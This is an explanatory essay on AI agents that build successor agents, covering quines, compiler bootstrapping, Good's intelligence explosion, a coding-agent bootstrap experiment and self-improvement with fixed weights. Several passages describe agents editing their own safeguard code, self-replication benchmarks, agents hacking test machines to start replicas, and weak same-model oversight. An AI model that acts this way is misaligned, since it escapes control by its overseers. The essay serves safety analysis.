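# AI agents that build agents like themselves

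## Programs that write programs, and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing actions. Most current agents are language models that run in a loop with tools for searching files, running commands and writing code. An agent is made of code, so an agent that writes code can write another agent, which may be able to write a third. The *builder* is the agent that writes another agent. The *successor* is the agent it writes, either to continue the builder's work or to replace it. A *lineage* is a chain of agents in which each one built the next.

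Lineages raise a safety problem because people may design and test the first agent carefully but have little to do with the tenth. The tenth may no longer have the aims and safeguards of the first, and people may be unable to tell. This problem is fairly new, but most of the ideas behind it are old. Programs have produced programs since the 1950s, and by then Stephen Kleene had worked out how a program can obtain a complete description of itself.

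### Weights and scaffold

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, treat an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's *weights*. A language model is a very large formula that predicts what comes after a stretch of text, and the weights are the numbers in that formula, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers, and they then stay fixed unless someone retrains the model. Σ (sigma) stands for the *scaffold*, which is everything else in the agent: the prompts (standing instructions in plain language), the memory, the tools and the control code that connects them. Many engineers call the scaffold a *harness*.

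A scaffold is mostly ordinary text, so an agent can open it, change a line and undo the change. Nobody can read the weights that way, and changing them usefully takes training, which requires suitable data and hardware. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. Weight changes are slower, but they consolidate a gain across many tasks.

Researchers who study agents that edit themselves often keep either the weights or the scaffold fixed. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) fix the weights θ and store the scaffold Σₜ as a repository of source code, so the agent at generation t is Aₜ = (θ, Σₜ).

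### One round of a coding agent's loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle that follows in Codex, the company's coding agent, and other coding agents work in much the same way:

1. The control code assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's task.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder.
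3. If the model returned a tool call, the control code runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The control code sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user in place of a tool call.

The model never touches the disk. It emits text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into action. A rule such as "ask a person before deleting anything" therefore often sits in the control code, and an agent with permission to edit its own control code can edit the rule along with everything else. (A model's training may also dispose it to refuse certain requests. That disposition sits in θ, where an edit to the scaffold does not remove it, though a different prompt may well get around it.)

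The loop doesn't change the weights either. What the agent learns during a run is added to the prompt, and it is lost when the run ends unless the scaffold saves it.

The loop stays the same if the task is "write a coding agent" instead of "fix this test". The model outputs source code, and a tool writes it to a file, which is a new scaffold, Σ′. If the new scaffold sends its prompts to the same model, the result is the agent (θ, Σ′), created without copying or retraining any weights.

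### How a program can produce itself

A program can produce itself, although this can seem logically impossible. To print its own text, the program seems to need that text inside it as a quotation. But the quotation is part of the text, so it would have to contain a quotation of itself, and so on without end.

A *quine* avoids the regress. The name honors the philosopher W. V. Quine, and it means a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

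```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. The template contains the text of both lines of the program, with a placeholder, `%r`, where the quoted template should go. The second line replaces the placeholder with the quoted template and prints the result. (In the template, `\n` marks a line break and `%%` stands for a plain percent sign.) The program avoids the regress because it stores the template only once and uses it in two ways, as the pattern and as the text inserted into it.

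Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalizes the trick. Take any computable procedure that needs two things, the text of a program and some further input. The theorem guarantees a program that behaves exactly as the procedure would if somebody had handed it that program's own text. In symbols, for every computable g there is a program e such that, for every input x,

φₑ(x) = g(e, x)

where φₑ is the function that e computes. One way to construct e is to start from a quine and, at the point where the quine would print the finished text, pass the text to g. If g just prints what it receives, e is a quine again. If g edits the text and launches the edited version, e is a program that makes an altered copy of itself and sets it running.

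In practice, nobody needs the theorem for this, because a program can open its own file and read it. Quine enthusiasts regard that as cheating, but coding agents can do it whenever they have access to their own source. The theorem shows that complete self-reference involves no contradiction, but it does not establish what the code will do when it runs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so a builder can have its successor's complete code and still be unable to settle some questions about how the successor will behave.

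### Von Neumann's machine

John von Neumann reached the same structure in the late 1940s while thinking about machines that build machines, though the full theory only appeared in 1966, after his death. His self-reproducing automaton has a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two in order. It also carries a description of all three.

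To reproduce, the controller first sets the constructor to work on the description. The constructor reads it as instructions and builds a new constructor, a new copier and a new controller. The offspring now lacks only a description, without which it cannot reproduce. The controller then sets the copier to work on the same description. The copier duplicates it symbol by symbol without interpreting it, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the offspring. As in the quine, the description is used once as instructions and once as data to copy. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they both copy and use as instructions for making proteins. Von Neumann had the scheme before James Watson and Francis Crick published DNA's structure in 1953.

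The split also determines what a lineage inherits. If the constructor gets a scratch that does not impair its work, its offspring will not have the scratch, because the description does not include it. A change to the description appears in the offspring and in every later generation, as long as the machine can still reproduce. Ren and colleagues credit von Neumann, and the logician John Myhill's more abstract treatment of 1964, with making clear how a system can generate successive versions of growing complexity by editing the descriptions it interprets. A coding agent's source repository is such a description, so a fix that the agent makes only in its running copy does not reach the next version.

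### Compilers that compile themselves

Engineers have been building tools with earlier versions of the same tools for more than sixty years, and compilers are the standard example. A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code, which a processor can run. It is common to write the compiler for a language in that same language, which raises the obvious question of what compiles the compiler. The answer is *bootstrapping*, in which a first version, made by other means, produces the later ones:

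1. The authors write the compiler for a language L in L itself. Call this source text S. So far nothing can run it.
2. They translate S with a foreign compiler, one that already accepts L, or at least as much of L as S uses. If none exists, they first write a small, crude one in another language. The output, C₁, is a working compiler.
3. They run C₁ on S. The output, C₂, is the compiler as translated by itself.
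4. As a check, they run C₂ on S to get C₃ and compare it with C₂.

C₁ follows the translation rules in S, but the foreign compiler generated C₁'s machine instructions, perhaps badly. C₁ then generated C₂'s instructions using the rules in S. Since C₁ and C₂ follow the same rules and compile the same source, their outputs, C₂ and C₃, should match exactly. If they differ, there is normally a bug somewhere. A match doesn't rule out bugs, because a compiler that makes the same mistake every time will also pass. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can even carry a hidden backdoor from version to version with no trace of it in the source.

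An early case is the Lisp compiler that Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote at MIT, which people usually date to 1962. Hart and Levin used an interpreter in place of the foreign compiler in the scheme above. An interpreter executes source code directly, without translating it first, which makes it much slower. They wrote and debugged their compiler as an ordinary Lisp program, ran it in the interpreter, and gave it its own source to compile. This took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090 because the slow interpreted version did most of the compiling. They punched the result onto cards so that nobody would have to repeat the compilation for each new system tape.

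In their memo, which the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family* quotes and lists as undated ("circa 1962?"), they call their compiler "the first compiler that has ever compiled itself by being executed interpretively". The last four words matter because the compiler for NELIAC, a relative of Algol, had bootstrapped itself in 1958. Even the narrower claim is open to some doubt, since Olsen, who dates the work to around 1961 in *The First Lisp Compiler*, notes that Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE might also qualify as the first.

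Hart and Levin expected compiled functions to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones and to take typically 70 to 80 percent of the storage, so the compiler became much faster and somewhat smaller by compiling itself. But the code it produced was no better, because the compiled version followed the same rules as the source. More rounds would have changed nothing, since each round starts from the same S. For the compiler to get better at compiling, a person had to improve S. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) ran the same sequence with a coding agent, using a short written specification in place of S.

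### Good's argument and the seed AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, asked in effect what would happen if the machine did the improving. One can set out his argument as follows:

1. An *ultraintelligent machine* is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
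3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can.
4. If the first such machine is the best that people could design, it could therefore design one better than itself.
5. The better machine would be in the same position, and so would its successor, and so on.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Ren and colleagues use the first half of that sentence as the epigraph of their survey and, like many who quote it, leave off the proviso.)

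Good did not spell out step 4, but the argument needs something like it, because a machine that is better than people at design can't necessarily improve on itself. With step 4 included, and assuming someone builds the first machine, the argument for one round of improvement is decent. Step 5 is weaker. It needs each new machine to be a better *designer* than the last, and an explosion needs the gains to stay large. Gains that keep halving, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, never add up to more than 2. The premises also don't establish whether a generation takes a week or thirty years, or how much new hardware each one requires.

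Nor did Good say how such a machine would work. Later researchers tried to build or specify the mechanism. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO treated its own heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to solve problems, as Lisp objects that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues relay the criticism that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and threw out the unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system in 1987 that would generate and evaluate modified descendants of itself, and in 2003 the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change helps. (Schmidhuber is also one of the survey's authors, and its history gives his work plenty of room.)

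Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term *seed AI* around 2000 for an AI that can improve its own intelligence by modifying its own architecture as well as by learning new things. A seed AI resembles Turing's "child machine" of 1950, which was to start simple and learn from teachers, but it also redesigns itself. It only has to start out good enough at designing AI systems to make a first improvement that helps it make a second. This is a much lower starting requirement than Good's, since the first machine doesn't have to be ultraintelligent, but the argument then depends almost entirely on step 5.

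Yudkowsky's seed AI could in principle rewrite any part of itself. The recent self-improving coding agents that Ren and colleagues discuss mostly rewrite Σ and leave θ as its developers trained it.

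## When an agent counts as building a system like itself

A compiler that compiles itself is easy to check because the same source should produce two matching binaries. For language-model agents, it is harder to say what has to match. In March 2026, Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology at KTH in Stockholm, ran a small experiment that makes a good test case.

### The coding-agent bootstrap

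Monperrus first prompted a language model to write a specification for a coding agent. The result is 926 words long. It covers the agent's interface, its behavior over several turns and after errors, and the loop of calling tools and reading their output. He gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Sonnet 4.6, with the prompt "implement the spec in a single python file". Claude Code wrote a working program that needed no manual edits. Monperrus then gave this new program the same specification and the same prompt, and it wrote another one. If s is the specification and F maps a specification and a coding agent to an implementation, then in his notation

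agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus compared both programs with the specification by hand and concluded that both satisfy it. He does not say how many attempts he made, so the success rate is unknown. He mentions that earlier or smaller models write programs that are invalid or behave wrongly, but not how often. He reports no agent₂ and no comparison of the two programs with each other, although he recommends testing whether a specification is ambiguous by giving it to two independent implementers and checking whether the results behave alike.

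In his blog post on the experiment, *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, Monperrus makes the bolder claim that the sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … "converges immediately". He reports only two members of that sequence. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because he defines two agents as equivalent if they pass the same tests against s, which makes any two programs that satisfy s equivalent, however else they differ. The compiler check is much stricter because it requires an exact match. But two runs of a language model usually produce different text, so an exact match between agent₀ and agent₁ would be surprising, and a mismatch would not indicate a bug.

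So an agent has to be judged against its specification, whereas a compiler can be judged by an exact match, and a 926-word specification leaves a lot open. If a specification has no rule about asking a person before deleting files, one implementation might ask and another might not, and both would satisfy it. Monperrus advises authors to treat behavior that the specification doesn't describe as intentionally undefined. That is sensible for ordinary software, but it lets the builder decide whether to include any safeguard that the authors forgot to specify. Monperrus tags the bootstrap post "concept-proposal" in *coding-agent*, the index of his posts on the subject, and that label seems accurate.

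F also has an argument that the notation omits. Neither program contains a language model. The first one has command-line options for the name of a model, the address of the service that runs it and the key that unlocks the service. A fuller version of the second equation would be

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀, θ)

where θ belongs to whatever model agent₀ calls. Claude Code and agent₀ each wrote only a scaffold.

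Relying on outside resources does not in itself disqualify an agent, since everything that reproduces takes something from its surroundings. Von Neumann's automaton, for example, drew on a supply of ready-made parts. But it matters whether the system reproduces the knowledge it builds with. Hart and Levin's Lisp compiler contained the rules for translating Lisp, so it reproduced those rules when it compiled itself. Most of a coding agent's knowledge of how to write Python is in θ, not in the scaffold that agent₀ reproduced. Monperrus's remark that the bootstrap only works with recent state-of-the-art models supports this. The scaffold is a loop for passing messages and running tools, and an engineer can read its description in under five minutes.

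### Four ways of being similar

"Like itself" can mean at least four things, and the experiment gives a different answer for each.

| Kind of similarity | What has to match | agent₀ and agent₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Same code | The text of the scaffold and the numbers in the weights | Monperrus reports no comparison of the scaffolds. The weights match if both agents call the same model. |
| Same function | Behavior on the same inputs | Both satisfy the specification. Their behavior beyond it is an open question. |
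| Same goal | What the agent works toward, including where its instructions leave room | Monperrus reports no test of this. |
| Same power to build further | The ability to build another working agent | agent₀ built agent₁. Monperrus does not report asking agent₁ to build anything. |

Two agents can be alike in some respects and different in others, in almost any combination. For example, they can run the same scaffold but behave differently because they call different models. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent edit its own scaffold over many generations while its model, a fairly small one from the Qwen family, stayed fixed. The final scaffold solved 93.3% of the tasks in Polyglot, a programming benchmark. When they moved the scaffold to a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9%. The scores are close, but a benchmark covers very little of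 what an agent does, and two models with nearly equal scores may respond quite differently to requests outside it.

Goals are the hardest to locate. In a chess program the goal is a scoring function that a programmer can point to. A language-model agent's goal comes partly from the user's task, partly from the standing instructions in the scaffold and partly from dispositions that training left in the weights. An agent that copies its instructions word for word into a successor on another model has therefore passed on only part of its goal. Two agents may also behave identically in every test and differ in a situation that no test covered. (If they behaved identically on every possible input, a difference in goal would have no practical consequences. But nobody can check every possible input.)

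An agent can inherit its builder's ability to build agents even if everything else about it is different. A coding agent can write a second coding agent in another programming language, with other instructions and on another model, and the second may be just as good at writing a third. But an agent that loses permission to write files may be unable to build anything, even if it answers most questions exactly as before.

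An agent can start improving its own code with few capabilities. The documentation of one self-improving coding agent, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes a minimal first version that lacks efficient tools for editing files and "can just about perform the meta-improvement task", that is, improving its own code. The developers expected it to build the missing tools itself.

Different safety worries depend on different similarities:

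- People may lose track of a long lineage. For this only the power to build further has to persist. The tenth agent may share no code with the first.
- Goals may drift. Here the power to build persists and the sameness of goal does not.
- A bad goal may become entrenched. This is the reverse of drift, because the danger lies in successors that inherit the goal faithfully. Whether sameness of goal is desirable depends on whether the first agent's goal was any good.
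- An agent may spread to so many machines that nobody can switch it off. Sameness of function is enough for this if the function includes making more copies. The agent need not be able to write software at all.
- A flaw may pass from one generation to the next. This requires some shared part. Monperrus points out that a compromise in the weights, in the service that runs the model or in the computing environment could silently affect every implementation, even if each builder writes its scaffold from scratch.

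### A definition

An agent A *builds a system like itself* if three conditions hold:

1. A makes a system A′ that is itself an agent.
2. A writes or trains at least part of A′. Duplicating existing files is not enough, and neither is starting an existing program on a new task.
3. A′ can build agents in its turn, given the tools and the access to models that A had.

Not every such A′ is a successor, because A may not have made it to continue its work or to replace it.

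The definition doesn't require an agent to share its builder's code, function or goal. Requiring the same code would exclude a builder that writes its successor from scratch, as agent₀ did. Requiring the same function would exclude improved agents, since they behave differently from their parents. Requiring the same goal would be worse, because it would exclude agents whose goals had drifted, which is the case people worry about most.

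It seems better to include every case that meets the three conditions, and to ask separately whether the two agents' code, function and goal match. One could object that this makes "like itself" a weak requirement, since a cautious coding agent that writes a reckless one meets all three. But if the reckless agent can go on building, it belongs to the lineage, and its recklessness is a finding about the lineage.

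Condition 3 covers only one generation. To cover more, we can define an agent's *building depth* as the length of the longest chain of new agents that it can start. An agent that can't build any agent has depth 0. An agent that can build others, but only ones of depth 0, has depth 1. If the chain's length has no limit, the depth is infinite. In the experiment, Claude Code built agent₀, which built agent₁, so Claude Code has a depth of at least 2 and agent₀ has a depth of at least 1. The experiment shows only that agent₁ has a depth of at least 0, which is true of any agent.

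The experiment shows that Claude Code built a system like itself, because agent₀ went on to build an agent. It does not quite show that agent₀ did the same, because Monperrus does not report running agent₁ as a builder. Agent₁ very probably can build an agent, since it satisfies the same specification and can call the same model, and running it once with the same prompt would test this directly. Each further generation would raise every bound on depth by one, but no finite number of generations would establish that the depth is infinite.

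Reliability matters as well as depth. If each agent succeeds in building a working successor with probability p, and the attempts are independent, a chain of n generations succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of ten generations succeeds about 90% of the time if p = 0.99 and about 35% of the time if p = 0.9. Monperrus reports one success at each step, which is compatible with either value of p and with much lower ones. Real lineages can do better than pⁿ if somebody tests each successor and lets the builder try again after a failure. The same arithmetic applies to passing on safeguards, but a missing safeguard may be much harder to notice than a program that doesn't run.

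### Replacing the old agent or keeping it

An agent can also change itself without making anything that looks like a second agent. In their 2013 work on tiling agents, designs that approve successors of the same design, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff treated self-modification as a special case of building a successor. Suppose an agent with the scaffold Σ wants to have the scaffold Σ′ instead. It can edit its own files, or it can do the following:

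1. It writes Σ′ to a new location and leaves its own files alone.
2. It starts an agent that runs Σ′ on the same weights.
3. It hands over its task, its memory and its permissions.
4. It stops.

When an agent builds a successor, the outcome is the same as if it had edited itself. So an argument that an agent can trust the successors it builds also covers the changes it makes to itself, whether or not the agents before and after the change count as the same agent.

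Programs that researchers call self-modifying often work this way. In the system Liu and colleagues describe, an agent edits a version of its code, and the result enters an archive as the agent's child. The parent stays in the archive, and the search may pick it again to produce another child. The system builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps the same kind of archive.

One way to test the claim is to leave out step 4, so that the old agent keeps running beside the new one. The old agent can then watch the new one, compare their outputs and shut the new one down if something goes wrong. An agent that stops running at step 4 can't do this, so it has to be right about its successor beforehand, unless a person keeps a backup and knows when to use it. Self-modification is therefore the harder case in this respect, as well as a narrower one.

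Two agents whose goals are worded identically may also want different things if the wording refers to the agent itself. In "keep my access to the server", "my" refers to a different agent in each case, whereas "get this test suite to pass" is the same goal for both. Two agents with identical code can therefore end up competing if the old agent keeps running after it builds the new one. This problem doesn't arise if the old agent stops, because only one agent is left for "my" to refer to.

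Permissions also differ between an agent that edits itself and a separate successor. Passwords, file access and logs usually belong to an account or a running process, so the edited agent keeps them, while the successor normally needs someone to grant them. An operator who reviews every new agent but not changes to existing ones would review the successor and miss the edited agent, even if both run the same code.

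Starting from one agent, the number of agents stays at one if each agent replaces itself with its successor. If every agent keeps running and builds one successor per round, there are 2ⁿ agents after n rounds, or 1,024 after ten.

So the claim holds when the question is whether the new agent will behave well on its own, but it is less useful for questions about how the old and new agents will interact or who will supervise them. The claim also needs a limit. Memory is part of the scaffold, but when an agent saves a note about a user's favorite date format, it is more natural to say that the agent has learned something than that it has built a successor.

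### Copies, sub-agents and other hard cases

**An agent that copies its files to another machine** has replicated, but it has not built anything by this definition, because condition 2 fails. The copy has the same code, and if it also runs on the same weights, it raises no new question about design. The worry is that it will spread. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for self-replication, requires more than a duplicate file. The model has to produce a working copy that is running, and the replication has to persist across different computing environments.

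The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the longest series of measurements. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, contains 86 tasks in 20 families. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, getting them running on new hardware, and keeping them running there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

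The tasks are simplified and run in controlled settings, and the models did better at the early stages than at the later ones. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had found no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The benchmark also tests the components separately. AISI argues that a model that fails these tests probably can't replicate on its own, but does not claim that passing all of them shows that it can.

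In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American security research group, reported that agents in a test network had broken into other computers and started working replicas there. The success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported that researchers regard it as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. The models were following instructions, however. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less alarming outcome on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

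According to Live in the Future, a minor outlet, the 6% and the 81% both belong to closed Anthropic models that installed the weights of Qwen, another company's freely available model. It reports that the open models that copied their own weights succeeded between 19% and 33% of the time. If this is right, the headline number is not a rate of self-copying. A Claude model that sets up a Qwen agent has deployed a different agent, and only the later installations, where Qwen installs Qwen, are copies. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model's own dispositions spread with it, because Claude's weights, and the dispositions in them, were not copied.

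**An agent that starts sub-agents on the same model** has usually not built a system like itself either. Typically it sends the model a new prompt with part of its own task, waits for the answer and continues. The sub-agent runs on an existing scaffold, often can't start agents of its own, and stops running once it has answered. It is not a successor, because it works for its parent and doesn't take over from it. If the parent writes new control code, tools and standing instructions, and the resulting agent can build agents too, then all three conditions hold, whatever the developers call it. The new agent is still a successor only if the parent made it to carry on the work or to replace the parent.

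**An agent that writes a calculator** fails condition 1, because a calculator doesn't pursue anything. But if the agent saves the calculator as a tool for its own later use, it has changed its own scaffold, and the agent with the tool may count as a successor to the one without it.

**An agent that designs agents unlike itself** can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. The standard example is Meta Agent Search, which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune published in 2024. A "meta agent" writes a new agent in code, and the system tests it on problems such as school mathematics or reading comprehension and stores it in an archive with its score. The meta agent reads the archive before it writes the next design, so earlier designs influence later ones, and the designs get better. The same meta agent writes every design, and an agent for answering mathematics questions doesn't write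 agents, so the archive isn't a lineage, though it can look like one. In the system of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the agent that solves the programming tasks also edits the code, so a child can become a builder.

**An agent that trains a new model** changes θ, which the coding-agent bootstrap did not. Weights alone are not an agent, so condition 1 requires someone to put the new model in a scaffold. If the model is a spam filter, the case doesn't count, for the same reason the calculator didn't. If it is a language model that can run as a coding agent, all three conditions may hold. The builder has then affected far more than it could through the scaffold, including the new agent's skills and its tendency to refuse certain requests. Condition 2 becomes a matter of degree when people and agents share the work. An agent that writes the training code while people choose the data and approve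 the run has built part of the new model, and calling it the only builder would be misleading.

### What "itself" refers to

All of this treats an agent, and therefore "itself", as a pair of weights and scaffold. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, argues that people discussing AI systems carry over assumptions about individuals that fit humans and not much else. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Whether it counts as one organism or thousands depends on why one is asking, and Kulveit thinks the same is often true of AI systems.

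Kulveit lists several things that could be the individual. It could be the instance, which is one conversation or run. It could be the model, meaning everything that runs on the same weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and roughly its personality through updates. It could also be the character, the fairly stable persona that a model presents. One set of weights can support many characters. Kulveit also conjectures that developers could probably recreate a character on different weights by training another model on enough data about it, but he reports no experiment.

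Whether agent₀ built a second individual in the coding-agent bootstrap depends on what "itself" means. If it means the weights, and both programs call the same model, then agent₀ built no second individual, only another piece of software for the same model to run in. If it means the instance, every run is a new individual, and agent₀ could have created one just by starting a second copy of its own program. If it means the character, the answer depends on the standing instructions that agent₀ wrote for agent₁ and on what the model's training contributes.

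For most questions about lineages, the pair (θ, Σ) is more practical, because a person can check whether either part has changed. The character matters most when asking whether two agents have the same goal. If a developer moves an assistant to a new model and trains it to keep its old manner, users may feel they are dealing with the same agent, although θ has changed completely. But a familiar manner is poor evidence that its goals have stayed the same. Kulveit himself warns that human assumptions about identity can lead people to overestimate how stable and goal-directed these systems are.

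The choice also has legal consequences. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that when an AI system causes harm, the first legal step is to identify which system did it. They note that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and that even a "single" agent is often a group of instances running on several models. If a builder writes a faulty successor and then stops, identification is harder because the builder is no longer running when the harm occurs.

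Kulveit also warns about supervision. Many safety schemes use one AI system to check another, on the assumption that the two are separate agents. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the right hand fence against the left. It is hard to make this a real fight because you know too much about what each hand will do. An agent that inspects a successor on the same weights may have a similar problem. It may overlook mistakes that it would have made too, or approve a plan because it would have chosen the same one. The toothpicks are only an analogy, and a model can certainly find some errors in its own work when asked. But if "itself" includes everything that runs on the same weights, such an inspection is closer to an agent rereading its own work than to a second opinion.

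## How building agents differs from growing more capable with fixed weights

Researchers use "self-improving" for agents that keep better notes, coding agents that rewrite their own control code, and setups in which one model trains another. To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether the change was to the context and memory, the rest of the scaffold, or the weights, and whether it produced an agent that can do the next round of building.

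Building an agent and growing more capable with fixed weights can each happen without the other. Monperrus's coding-agent bootstrap produced a new agent, but he reports no gain in ability, since the new program only had to meet the old specification. Memento, described in *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), stores past cases for an agent to reuse, which improves the agent without retraining its model or building another agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own scaffold, does both, because the edited agent scores higher and can also make the next edit. Another model can also rewrite an agent's scaffold. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one model improved the scaffold of a smaller one that plans trips.

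Systems that change weights also differ in whether the improved model takes part in the next round of building. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude rewrote the scaffold around another model and then trained that model. In *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a group of coding agents trained a model with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Both trained models got better, but neither took part in the next round. In SEAL (Adam Zweiger and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the data for its own further training, and the updated model can then write more.

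| What changed | Case without a new builder | Did capability rise? | Case with a new builder | Did capability rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and memory | Memento | Yes | Workers in A-Evolve-Training, which start each round with rewritten instructions (borderline) | Yes, judging by the models they trained |
| Scaffold | The trip planner of Tian and colleagues | Yes | The coding-agent bootstrap | No gain reported |
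| Scaffold | The legal classifier in SIA, before any training | Yes | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes |
| Weights | The 30-billion-parameter model in A-Evolve-Training | Yes | SEAL | On new tasks, but scores on earlier tasks fell |

The workers in A-Evolve-Training are a borderline case of agents building agents. Each round starts fresh copies of the same coding agent and changes only their instructions, which another agent rewrites based on the previous round. That agent therefore writes a very small part of each new worker.

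"Capability" in the table means performance on the system's tasks, which may have little to do with building agents. Improving a trip planner, for example, doesn't make it better at writing trip planners. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as using gains in a system to make it better at producing further gains, and warns that repeated optimization alone does not establish it. If the same builder works on the same product for a hundred rounds, the product may get much better while the builder doesn't improve. Coding agents are a partial exception because an agent's scaffold is code, so skill at coding carries over to building agents at least in part.

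### More computation on each task

The simplest way to get more out of fixed weights is to use more computation. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or the scaffold can send it the same question many times and choose among the answers. Suppose a model solves a task with probability 0.1 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the scaffold then needs a way to identify a correct answer, such as a good test suite for code. Without one, it may have to choose the most common answer, which may be a mistake the model makes often.

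A majority vote gets a task right only if fewer than half of the voters fail on it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) checked this condition with 30 agents on 55 programming tasks. A majority failed on 23 of the tasks (42%), and every round had at least one task that all 30 agents failed. The agents all ran on models from one family, so a more varied group might do better.

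They also prove that picking the best of several agents' answers reaches the ceiling of the best single agent but can't exceed it. This holds because they define the ceiling as the highest quality reachable on any task. It doesn't hold for the share of tasks solved. If one agent solves only task A and another solves only task B, a scaffold with a reliable checker solves both.

Extra computation can also help much less than a better scaffold. *TTHE* (2026) compares the two on BIRD, a benchmark of questions that a model answers by querying databases. Voting over repeated samples raised accuracy from 12.0% to 16.0%, while rewriting the scaffold raised it to 50.0%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because proposing and judging new scaffolds also takes computation. More rewriting didn't always help either. With a single line of proposals, one round gave 46.0% and three rounds gave 40.0%.

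None of this creates a new agent, or even a lasting change in the old one.

### Memory and saved skills

An agent gains something lasting when its scaffold saves what it learned. Tian and colleagues' trip planner has a *state ledger*, which tracks what the agent has established during a task with many steps, such as which flights it has found. It also has a *lessons file*, which holds advice distilled from earlier runs. When the researchers removed components one at a time, they found that the ledger, the lessons file and some newly invented tools accounted for most of the gain. The components that enforced rules, such as a checkpoint halfway through and a gate before the agent could submit its plan, mostly made no measurable difference.

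Memory can also make an agent worse in some respects. With the larger of their two main models, the lessons file increased the share of plans that rested on claims the agent had never looked up. (Saved notes may shift an agent's goals as well, which is a different problem.)

A saved skill is a memory that the agent can run. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, writes short programs for tasks like crafting a tool and keeps the ones that work, so it can use them in later tasks without working the steps out again. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of a coding agent stuck on a test that passes and fails at random. The agent writes a small script that runs the test in isolation. The script stays available in later rounds, so the agent can check repairs it couldn't check before.

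They admit they have no principled way to tell where ordinary reasoning ends and a new ability begins. Writing a software test is reasoning about code the agent already has, but running the test is more like acquiring a tool. It is similarly hard to say when saved skills amount to a new builder. A Minecraft recipe doesn't, but a saved program for writing and testing agents comes close, because it may let an agent build agents that it otherwise couldn't.

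### Rewritten tools and control code

The largest gains with fixed weights seem to come from rewriting the scaffold more broadly. Tian and colleagues did this in rounds:

1. The planner runs on 48 development tasks, four times each.
2. Another model, Kimi K3, reads a report on the runs and proposes two edits to the scaffold.
3. The system tests both edits. It rejects an edit if, for example, the average score drops by more than 0.02.
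4. It keeps the better surviving edit and measures the new scaffold afresh before the next round.

They then tested the new scaffold on 72 tasks that the loop had never used. The score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, and from 0.32 to 0.44 with the larger Qwen3.5-9B. The score is the share of runs that deliver a usable plan multiplied by the average quality of the delivered plans. The 4B model delivered a plan in 55% of runs before and 90% after. On tasks where it delivered a plan both with the full scaffold and with almost none, quality barely differed. So the new scaffold mostly helped the small model finish, by stopping it from repeating the same tool call until it ran out of steps.

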